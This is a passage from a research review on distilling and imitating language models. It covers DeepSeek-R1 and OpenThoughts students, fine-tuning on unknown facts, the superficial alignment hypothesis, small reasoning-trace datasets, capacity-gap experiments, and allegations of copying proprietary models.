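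The resulting model, Orca, had 13 billion parameters. It scored more than twice as high as Vicuna on BIG-Bench Hard, where it matched ChatGPT, and 42% higher than Vicuna on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions. On the exams it was a few points behind ChatGPT and further behind GPT-4. These results are good evidence against the view that imitation can transfer only style. They are weaker evidence that the explanations caused the improvement, because Orca also had about 70 times as many training examples as Vicuna, more varied tasks and a second, stronger teacher. Some of its training prompts were also multiple-choice questions, like those in many exams.

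Reasoning models made much richer explanations available. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning to write thousands of tokens of working before it answers. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem from a partly trained version of R1 and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 examples. It added 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, then trained open Qwen and Llama models on the whole set with SFT and no reinforcement learning.

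| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

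R1 itself scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but well below it on the science and programming tests. The 14B and 32B students beat GPT-4o on all three.

DeepSeek also tried to get the same result without a teacher, by giving a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model reached 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student of the same size. Early attempts at reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter model had not meaningfully improved it, and its longer answers tended to become repetitive. This fits the argument about support, since a small model would rarely write a long, successful solution by itself.

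R1's weights are public, but Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) had already used a proprietary model, OpenAI's o1, as a teacher. They fine-tuned a base model on tens of thousands of o1's outputs and obtained strong results on difficult mathematics. They also wrote that such distillation was widespread and often undisclosed.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built open reasoning datasets and ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose examples. Their final dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 are in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. The table compares 7-billion-parameter students trained on successive datasets with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model for OpenThinker3.

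| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

The choice of questions and the teacher also changed between rows, so the table overstates the effect of quantity alone. For example, the last step added only 20% more data, but the AIME 2025 score rose by almost 15 points. Guha and colleagues also varied quantity separately, from 316 to 31,600 examples with the same recipe, and scores rose with the amount of data. Gudibande and colleagues saw the opposite when they added more ChatGPT conversations.

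Scores from different laboratories are not always comparable. Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student at 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, whereas DeepSeek reported 49.1%. OpenThinker3, the student trained on OpenThoughts3, scored 20.5 points above the first figure but less than five above the second. On AIME 2024, the two measurements of DeepSeek's student were much closer, at 51.3% and 55.5%.

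### Why reasoning transferred better than chat answers

A chat answer often gives a conclusion without the work behind it. For example, the answer to 47 × 86, which is 4,042, is hard to predict directly from the question. A worked solution first gives 47 × 80 = 3,760, then 47 × 6 = 282, then the sum, and each step is much easier to predict from the ones before it. R1's solutions also contain checks and changes of approach, which give the student model examples of recovering from mistakes and so may limit compounding errors. DeepSeek argues that solutions written by people often leave these parts out.

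This explanation is plausible, but the scores of Orca and the R1 students don't confirm it, because those models' training data also differed from the earlier chat data in several other ways. A student trained on visible steps also may not learn the whole process. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, R1's students did not vary the length of their reasoning as R1 did.

Checking the teacher's answers seems to matter less than one might expect. DeepSeek kept only correct solutions, but Guha and colleagues tested whether filtering helps. They generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. Students averaged 64.8 on the maths tests after training on a random selection of maths answers, and 61.4 after training on answers that GPT had verified. Other filters did no better than keeping all the answers in any of the three subjects. A wrong solution from a strong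 teacher may still contain many useful steps, and a filter may remove the hardest problems. The result could be different with a teacher that is usually wrong.

Base models had also improved since 2023. According to Guha and colleagues, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student started from Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics. This specialisation was not essential, since the Llama student scored almost as high and OpenThinker3 started from a general model. But newer models may already have been able to do some of this reasoning, and R1's examples may have worked partly by drawing it out. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI released o1 and so could not have trained on o1's outputs. With no teacher's solutions to copy, the model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned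 version, so part of the skill was already within its reach. Training the LLaMA models of 2023 on R1's solutions would show how much the base model contributed, but none of these studies did this.

The narrower range of tasks has more direct support as an explanation. Mathematics and programming made up 92% of the 4.3 billion tokens in DeepSeek's examples, which averaged about 5,400 tokens each. Training on these examples is closer to local imitation than to copying everything a chatbot does, and local imitation had already worked with the weak base models of 2023. Mathematics also requires fewer separate facts than Natural Questions, so a student can reuse the same methods on many problems.

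The gains were correspondingly narrow. OpenThinker3 scored 10.2 on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test that covers many specialist subjects, while the model it started from scored 12.7. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested OpenThinker3 on tasks that require a model to act over many steps, such as fixing software. OpenThinker3 averaged 0.6%, and its best score on any test was 2.7%. Several 32-billion-parameter models trained for software work averaged between 20% and 35%. The models differ in size, so training doesn't account for the whole difference, but skill at competition problems did not carry over to these tasks.

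DeepSeek used 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. But Huang and colleagues needed only tens of thousands of examples, while training on the 17,000 examples in Bespoke-Stratos left the AIME 2024 score unchanged and coincided with a nine-point drop in programming. So there is no fixed amount of data at which imitation stops being shallow. More data helps when it covers the relevant skill, and how much is needed probably depends on how much of that skill the base model already has.

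### Disputes over copying proprietary models

In January 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, published in Scientific American that September. DeepSeek also acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper adds that a significant number of the answers on those pages came from OpenAI models and that the base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly.

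Two outside researchers found the denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University considered it as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure it was true, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's data. The replications suggest that DeepSeek didn't need to copy, which makes copying less likely but doesn't rule it out.

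In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges mainly targeted programming, tool use and multi-step reasoning. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic based the attributions on IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Its post contains no replies from the three companies, and DeepSeek's earlier denial concerned only R1 and OpenAI.

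If the figures are right, MiniMax's exchanges alone outnumber the examples DeepSeek used to train R1's students by about 16 to 1. But an exchange may not be a training target. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce data for SFT. It says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria. A student that learns from such grades on its own answers is not imitating Claude's text. Other prompts may have produced tasks for reinforcement learning.

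Anthropic concludes that these companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. Its evidence concerns accounts and traffic, so it supports the claim that copying took place much better than the claim that copying contributed significantly to their progress. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the accusation to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. It notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models, and Fortune (2026) questioned where the alleged conduct departs from standard industry practice.

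Independent researchers can look for traces of a teacher in a model's behaviour. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer-service tasks that require tools. Two models may take the same step simply because the task demands it, so the researchers set aside the tools that every successful model used and compared the optional ones, such as an extra check of a customer's email address. They combined agreement on these choices with two other measures, covering the order of actions and the reuse of earlier results.

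Moonshot's Kimi-K2, in its reasoning mode, had a combined similarity to Claude of 82.7%, the highest of any model from another company and almost equal to the 83.0% of Anthropic's Opus 4.1. GPT-5 scored 76.1%. To check that the measure responds to distillation, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 of Claude's task records. Its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

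The evidence is suggestive, but other results in the same study weaken it. Without its reasoning mode, Kimi-K2 scored 77.9%, below OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 79.5%. On tasks that both models completed, Kimi-K2's optional tool choices matched Claude's 66% of the time and GPT-5's only 14%. But on tasks that both models failed, its choices matched GPT-5's slightly more often than Claude's (39% against 36%). The study did not include any model from MiniMax, which Anthropic says did most of the copying. It also had no confirmed student among public models to use as a benchmark, because R1's distilled students failed too many of the tasks.

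Since the companies have not disclosed their training data, traffic records and similarity scores cannot show how much a model gained from copying. Measuring that gain would require a second version of the model, trained in the same way but without the copied outputs. Similar habits could also come from web pages that contain Claude's text, or from developers who independently chose similar training tasks. Even proof of copying would not show whether the imitation was shallow. In the controlled test, 200 examples were enough to make Qwen's habits noticeably more like Claude's, so a strong resemblance could come from a small amount of copying that added little ability.

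## Experiments on whether fine-tuning adds knowledge, skill or wording

Comparing finished imitation models rarely shows what fine-tuning added, because the base model, teacher and data all differ at once. Controlled experiments instead test what a model can do before fine-tuning, then change one property of its training data. The experiments on facts also test an objection to Schulman's argument, which is that fine-tuning can simply teach a student the facts it lacks.

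### What happens when a model learns new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short factual questions in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first measured which answers the model already knew by asking each question with 10 different sets of worked examples. For each set, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, and as highly known if the most probable answer was right with all 10 sets. Two classes in between covered facts that the model got right only some of the time. About 36% of the facts were unknown and 24% were highly known.

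The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions concerned other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out of the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and the more unknown facts the data contained, the worse it did on the test. Across the runs, test accuracy in percent was roughly

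36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K is the number of known facts the model has learned, as a share of the whole training set, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half costs 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. The measured drop between the best point and full memorisation was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. A training set with nothing but unknown facts damaged even secure knowledge. Accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same stretch of training.

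The model scored higher after training on facts that it sometimes got right (43.6%) than after training only on highly known facts (40.5%). Most of the gain came on test questions about facts that it also sometimes got right, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model better at retrieving facts that it had already learned but recalled inconsistently.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but later work found the same pattern in others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned 95% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on other well-known facts fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When the model was trained only on known facts, that accuracy ended at 96%. The objection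 to Schulman is therefore partly right. SFT can add facts, but adding them with ordinary SFT makes the model less accurate on facts it already knew.

*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaMA models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse on factual questions than models fine-tuned on 240. Up to 90% of the changes to the models' parameters added nothing to their knowledge, and undoing these changes could improve their answers.

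### Learned guessing

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, made Schulman's explanation of such errors more precise. A model that cannot connect a question to its answer can still lower its training loss by learning which answers are common among such questions. They predicted that it would make the same blind guess whenever a test question was unfamiliar.

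To check, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, the correct letters were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the answers to familiar questions still included all four letters, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split over all four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

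Kang and colleagues did the same with open questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model then abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets to training questions at random, the model still abstained, but its abstentions no longer depended on how familiar the question was. Training a student on a teacher's "I don't know" answers therefore teaches it little about its own limits unless teacher and student lack the same facts.

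Gekhman and colleagues also relabelled unknown facts in this way, using a training set where half the facts were unknown. Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of the full set. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, and right answers fell from 43 to about 36.

Long answers are harder to sort because one answer can mix known and unknown facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split human-written chat answers into single claims and tested the base model, Qwen3 4B, on each one. They then trained it on three versions of the answers, which contained the same number of refusals but differed in how many of the factual claims the model already knew. An automatic checker compared the trained models' biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia.

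| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training only on known claims made the model more reliable but less informative, since it refused far more often and made fewer true claims in total. Half-known targets were almost as bad for reliability as unknown ones. Kang and colleagues' results suggest a reason. In the all-known version, the only training examples of how to respond to a lack of knowledge were refusals, whereas the other versions also contained confident answers to questions the model couldn't have answered.

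Becker and colleagues also trained the model on its own answers, a method from earlier work, but this did not help. The supported share was 34.0%, compared with 36.0% after training on the human answers as written. The model's answers include its mistakes, so a target can be very close to the model's outputs without reflecting the model's knowledge.

### Interference between similar facts

A model may lose facts it could recall before because new facts overwrite old ones about similar things, rather than because it is guessing. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a Qwen model which country each of many invented places belonged to. Some places had names assembled from those of real cities, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new places, its accuracy on real places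 fell by 39 points after training on the city-like names and by at most 4 points after training on the identifiers.

They then made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two tokens in each city-like name. With 10,000 places per condition, the losses were 10.3 points for the city-like names, 7.2 with one token replaced, 3.8 with two replaced and 2.1 for the identifiers. If the model had only learned to answer without knowing, all four kinds of name should have caused similar losses, since all the places were equally unknown.

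This is strong evidence for interference but weaker evidence against learned guessing, because a model could learn to guess only about places with strange names, and that habit would not spread to Milan. The studies also measure different errors. Kaplan and colleagues tracked questions the model had answered correctly before, while Kang and colleagues looked mostly at what happened as questions became less familiar, so both causes may well operate.

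In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the harm from training on unknown facts also depends on how those facts are spread across different kinds. They invented biographies with four attributes, such as a person's university and degree subject, and first taught the model some of them to control what it knew. When every training fact about one attribute was unknown, the model's accuracy on that attribute for people it already knew fell by more than half. The damage was much smaller when the training data included some known facts about the attribute, even with the same overall proportion of unknown facts. A developer who measures only that overall proportion could therefore miss a small topic in which every fact is new to the model.

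Dang and colleagues repaired much of this damage by adding a few known facts late in training. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier snapshot. This reduced the drop in performance on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

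Gekhman and colleagues agreed with Gudibande and colleagues that most factual knowledge comes from pretraining. *LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) had already made a broader claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. The main evidence was that fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples produced a competitive assistant. If the hypothesis is right, fine-tuning can teach a student model little beyond its teacher's style.

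Lin and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of tuning token by token. They gave each prefix of a tuned model's answers to its base model and compared the two models' most likely next tokens. These matched at most positions, and most of the differences were in stylistic tokens, such as connecting phrases and disclaimers. This token-shift analysis supports the hypothesis, but it can understate a change in substance. The base model only had to continue an answer that the tuned model had begun, and it might not have produced that beginning itself. Tokens also differ in importance, since a change in one stylistic token, such as writing "wait" before rechecking a sum, may change the answer.

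A thousand examples may be enough for conversation but not for reasoning. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing amounts of data and sorted the remaining errors into types, including formatting and reasoning errors. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, 100 examples removed most of the formatting errors that training could remove, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500 examples. Accuracy grew roughly as D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant. If b were 5, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15.

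They also trained one Llama-3 8B model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the maths model 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24% of the time. As with the ChatGPT copies, the preferences mostly measured presentation, so LIMA's good ratings as an assistant are weak evidence of how well it reasons.

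Rising accuracy doesn't show whether the skill is new, because a base model might already solve a problem occasionally and need thousands of examples to do so reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with facts. They asked Llama-3 8B about 100 news events from after its training data ended, and it answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. Fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained nothing about these events raised this to 32%. The model hadn't learned about the events, but it may have learned to handle the format or to make better-informed guesses.

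### Measuring how much information a model needs

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the hypothesis into something measurable. They ask how short a computer program can be if it has to bring a given model up to a given score. The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity is

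C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

If a very short program can greatly improve a model's performance on a task, that suggests the model already contained most of what the task requires. Three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. The improvement depended on pretraining. The best program found for Olmo3 7B reached 67.6% with the pretrained weights and 1.1% with random ones.

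Reaching a model's best score can take far more information. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its maximum on GSM8K. This largely reconciles LIMA with its critics, because a little information is enough for a respectable score and the remaining points require much more. But the hypothesis is hard to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit on how short a program must be or how high a score must be to count as superficial. Their program lengths are also upper bounds, since someone might find a shorter program.

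After post-training, lengthening programs beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved SmolLM3 or Olmo3 7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making the models' existing abilities easier to reach. But the developers had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training, so some of the effect may come from practice on questions like those in the test.

To store training examples in a program, Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress them with the model itself, which takes about −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p. The compressed length of a target is its total surprisal, so a more distant target takes more space. Qwen-2.5-7B's average surprisal on Qwen-3-8B's maths solutions was 0.65 nats per token, or 0.94 bits. A thousand solutions of 5,000 tokens each would therefore take up about 0.6 megabytes. This is an upper limit on the useful information in them, because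 unfamiliar wording also takes up space.

### Large gains from a thousand reasoning traces

In 2025, *s1* and *LIMO* seemed to extend LIMA's claim from conversation to reasoning. Each obtained large gains in competition mathematics by fine-tuning on roughly 1,000 worked solutions, or traces. Both started from a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters that had already seen a lot of mathematics. Such a model can carry out most of the individual steps and mainly has to learn to keep going and check its work, which long traces demonstrate repeatedly. A thousand traces of several thousand tokens each also contain far more text than a thousand chat answers.

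The same number of traces helps weaker students much less. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) trained students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on 1,000 to 2,300 correct solutions from various teachers. In 41 of 54 student-teacher pairs, the students scored lower than before training.

Researchers disagree about whether training in the successful cases draws out an ability the model already has (elicitation) or teaches it a new one. The small number of examples favours elicitation. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) also supports elicitation. It found that reinforcement learning produced a higher GSM8K score when it followed SFT on eight short, wrong sums than when it followed SFT on thousands of correct solutions. SFT evidently taught little more than a layout in that experiment.

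However, the number of examples is a poor measure of how much they could teach. The 0.6 megabytes calculated above is about a thousand times the size of the program that took Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Studies of models' internals haven't settled the matter either. Kim and colleagues cite one in which distillation implanted new mechanisms and another in which it repurposed existing ones. A more direct test would be to sample the base model thousands of times on the problems that fine-tuning helped it solve. If correct solutions appeared among the samples, training mostly made them more likely. If none appeared, the elicitation explanation would be harder to defend, though a larger sample might still contain one.

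Most plausibly, strong students can already do the individual steps and may learn how to organise them over a long solution. That would explain why so few traces were enough for *s1* and *LIMO*, and why the same number may not be enough for every student.

### What distilled reasoners take from their teachers

A student model may organise its work as its teacher does or only write as much. Hu and colleagues found that models distilled from R1 matched human effort less well than comparable models without that training, and they attribute the difference to verbosity. The distilled models used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the comparison models, and Hu and colleagues conclude that distillation increases length by a fixed factor regardless of difficulty.

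The reported correlations contradict the simplest version of this explanation, that the students lengthened every answer by the same factor. The correlations are between the logarithm of answer length and the logarithm of human reaction time. Making every answer 2.44 times as long would raise each log length by the same amount and leave the correlation unchanged. The correlation fell, so the students must have changed which problems they used more tokens on. They did not adopt R1's pattern of token use, since theirs correlated with it at 0.32, slightly below the comparison models' 0.39, though the comparison models were instruction-tuned relatives of the students and most of the students had not started from them. The result is good evidence that R1's pattern of when to reason longer did not transfer.

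Kim and colleagues looked for the long-winded behaviour in the students' weights. They trained the students with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, here with 16 directions of change per layer. They made the teachers by blending the weights of a reasoning model with those of a short-answer model in different proportions. The teacher abruptly stopped producing its long monologue at some point in the blend, and the students' weight changes shifted most near that point.

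Students whose teachers still produced a monologue shared 5 to 8 of the 16 directions. When Kim and colleagues removed these directions, words such as "wait" and "recheck" appeared only 0.2% to 10% as often as before, and the students wrote short, complete solutions. Adding the directions at double strength to a student of the short-answer teacher brought the words back, but the student then rarely finished a solution, so reflective wording can appear without useful reflection.

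This locates the behaviour only roughly, because in most student-teacher pairs, removing random directions of equal strength often worked nearly as well. We also can't use it to find where a reasoning skill is stored, because most of these students had lost accuracy in training, and no edit raised their average above the untrained models' average.

Checking every step tests substance more directly, but ordinary prose is hard to check automatically. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial word problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step needs. They trained small models from scratch on valid solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems.

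| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (hardest seen in training) | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces were well formed and had no arithmetic errors. Nearly all of them failed because a step used the wrong quantity, which a reader would notice only by checking the original problem. Some of the correct answers were probably luck, since all answers were whole numbers from 0 to 22 and always answering 0 would have been right about 15% of the time.

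These models had 124 million parameters, no pretraining on ordinary text and no stronger model as a teacher, so the 31.6% is not an estimate for distilled reasoners. The experiment does show that valid targets don't guarantee valid reasoning on problems harder than those in training. A valid trace is also limited evidence of how the model solved a problem, because the model may have reached its answer by some other computation. Puduppully and colleagues found that even an invalid trace can help. When they scrambled the opening steps of the training solutions, about 10% of the sentences, the model produced no valid traces but still solved 60.1% of the hardest problems.

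## Experiments that swap a weaker teacher for a stronger one

A thousand reasoning traces were enough to improve strong students, but similar numbers left many small students worse than before. Researchers can investigate why by keeping the student fixed and changing the teacher. They have found many cases in which a student learns less from a much stronger teacher than from a moderately stronger one, so the quality of the targets is not the only thing that matters. They call this the capacity gap, and they disagree about its cause and about how often it should affect a developer's choice of teacher.

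### The capacity gap in image classification

Early evidence comes from image classifiers. The student sees the same images whichever teacher it has. It learns to match the teacher's probability for every category, such as 80% for wolf and 15% for husky, and usually learns from the correct label too. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) trained a small network, ResNet18, on ImageNet photos with three teachers.

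| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error if distillation stops partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.24% | – |
| ResNet18 | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| ResNet34 | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

The teacher's error fell by more than six points from the second row to the last, but the student's error rose slightly. Every student that kept its teacher to the end did worse than one that learned from the labels alone. Late in training, these students were matching the teacher at the expense of the labels. Dropping the teacher partway through fixed that problem, but the weakest teacher still produced the best student. Changing the teacher moved the student's error by less than half a point, so the safest conclusion from this table is that a much better teacher brought no benefit.

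In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) found that a two-layer student improved and then declined as its teacher grew from four layers to ten. They suggested that a larger teacher predicts better but is harder to copy, and that its more confident probabilities carry less information about which wrong answers are nearly right. Cho and Hariharan doubted the explanation based on confidence, because softening the teacher's probabilities did not help their students.

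Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed training a medium-sized network on the large teacher's outputs, then using it to teach the small student. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a two-layer student scored 70.16% without a teacher, 72.57% when it learned directly from a ten-layer teacher, and 73.51% when it learned through a four-layer intermediate, so the intermediate added less than one point. The best intermediate was about halfway between student and teacher in accuracy, not in size. Cho and Hariharan tried the same method with other networks and found that it performed almost exactly like learning directly from the large teacher. They had more success when they stopped the large teacher's training early. The two studies used different networks and differed in how thoroughly they tuned each run, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

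Cho and Hariharan blamed the student's limited capacity. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested that explanation by training networks to copy teachers with the same architecture, so that an exact match was possible. A very small network trained on handwritten digits learned to agree with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. A larger network, ResNet-56, agreed with its teacher much less often on a harder set of images, even when trained on extra synthetic images. Students did not fully match their teachers even on the training images. Stanton and colleagues identify optimisation as a key reason, meaning that training failed to find the matching weights even though they existed.

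When ResNet-56 students were trained to copy a single ResNet-56 teacher, those that matched it less closely were more accurate, and some beat it. But when the teacher was a combination of three networks, closer matching went with slightly higher accuracy. So if a student fails to match its teacher, we can't conclude that it was too small or that it learned little.

### Long reasoning and large teachers

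Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked for a capacity gap in written reasoning. They fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to problems from the 7,500-problem training set of MATH, a set of competition-style questions. To compare long with short reasoning, they used solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. To compare large with small teachers, they used Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. They kept only problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved, which left 5,383 for reasoning length and 4,539 for teacher size.

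The scores below are averages over five maths tests. Li and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Difference | 72B teacher | 3B teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | 16.9 | 20.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | 32.2 | 33.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | 39.7 | 39.4 | +0.3 |
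| Qwen 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | 48.9 | 42.3 | +6.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | 52.9 | 49.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | 59.5 | 53.0 | +6.5 |
| Llama 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | 16.5 | 18.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | 32.8 | 31.2 | +1.6 |
| Llama 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | 25.6 | 25.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | 57.6 | 53.3 | +4.3 |

Every student with up to 3 billion parameters scored lower after training on long traces than on short ones, and every student with at least 7 billion scored higher. The small students' losses were measured on large tests. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 10.7 points lower on the 5,000 test problems of MATH and 7.9 points lower on GSM8K. The 32-billion-parameter model's average gain of 13.7 points is less precise, because all five tests count equally and 10.5 of those points come from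 two competitions with only 70 problems between them. That model also gained 13.2 points on 675 olympiad problems, so the gain is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

The evidence that small students learn less from large teachers is much weaker. Five problems in one competition account for most of the smallest Qwen student's 3.5-point loss. When Li and colleagues used pairs of Gemma or Llama teachers instead, that student lost less than 0.7 points. The results for large students are also less informative than they look, because the small teacher had only 3 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter student could probably have written better solutions than the small teacher, so it unsurprisingly learned more from the 72-billion-parameter one.

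The student's earlier training mattered as well as its size. A mathematics-specialised version of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost much less from long traces than the general version. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that small students struggle partly because they know too little about the subject. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, generally showed a larger gap than instruction-tuned ones.

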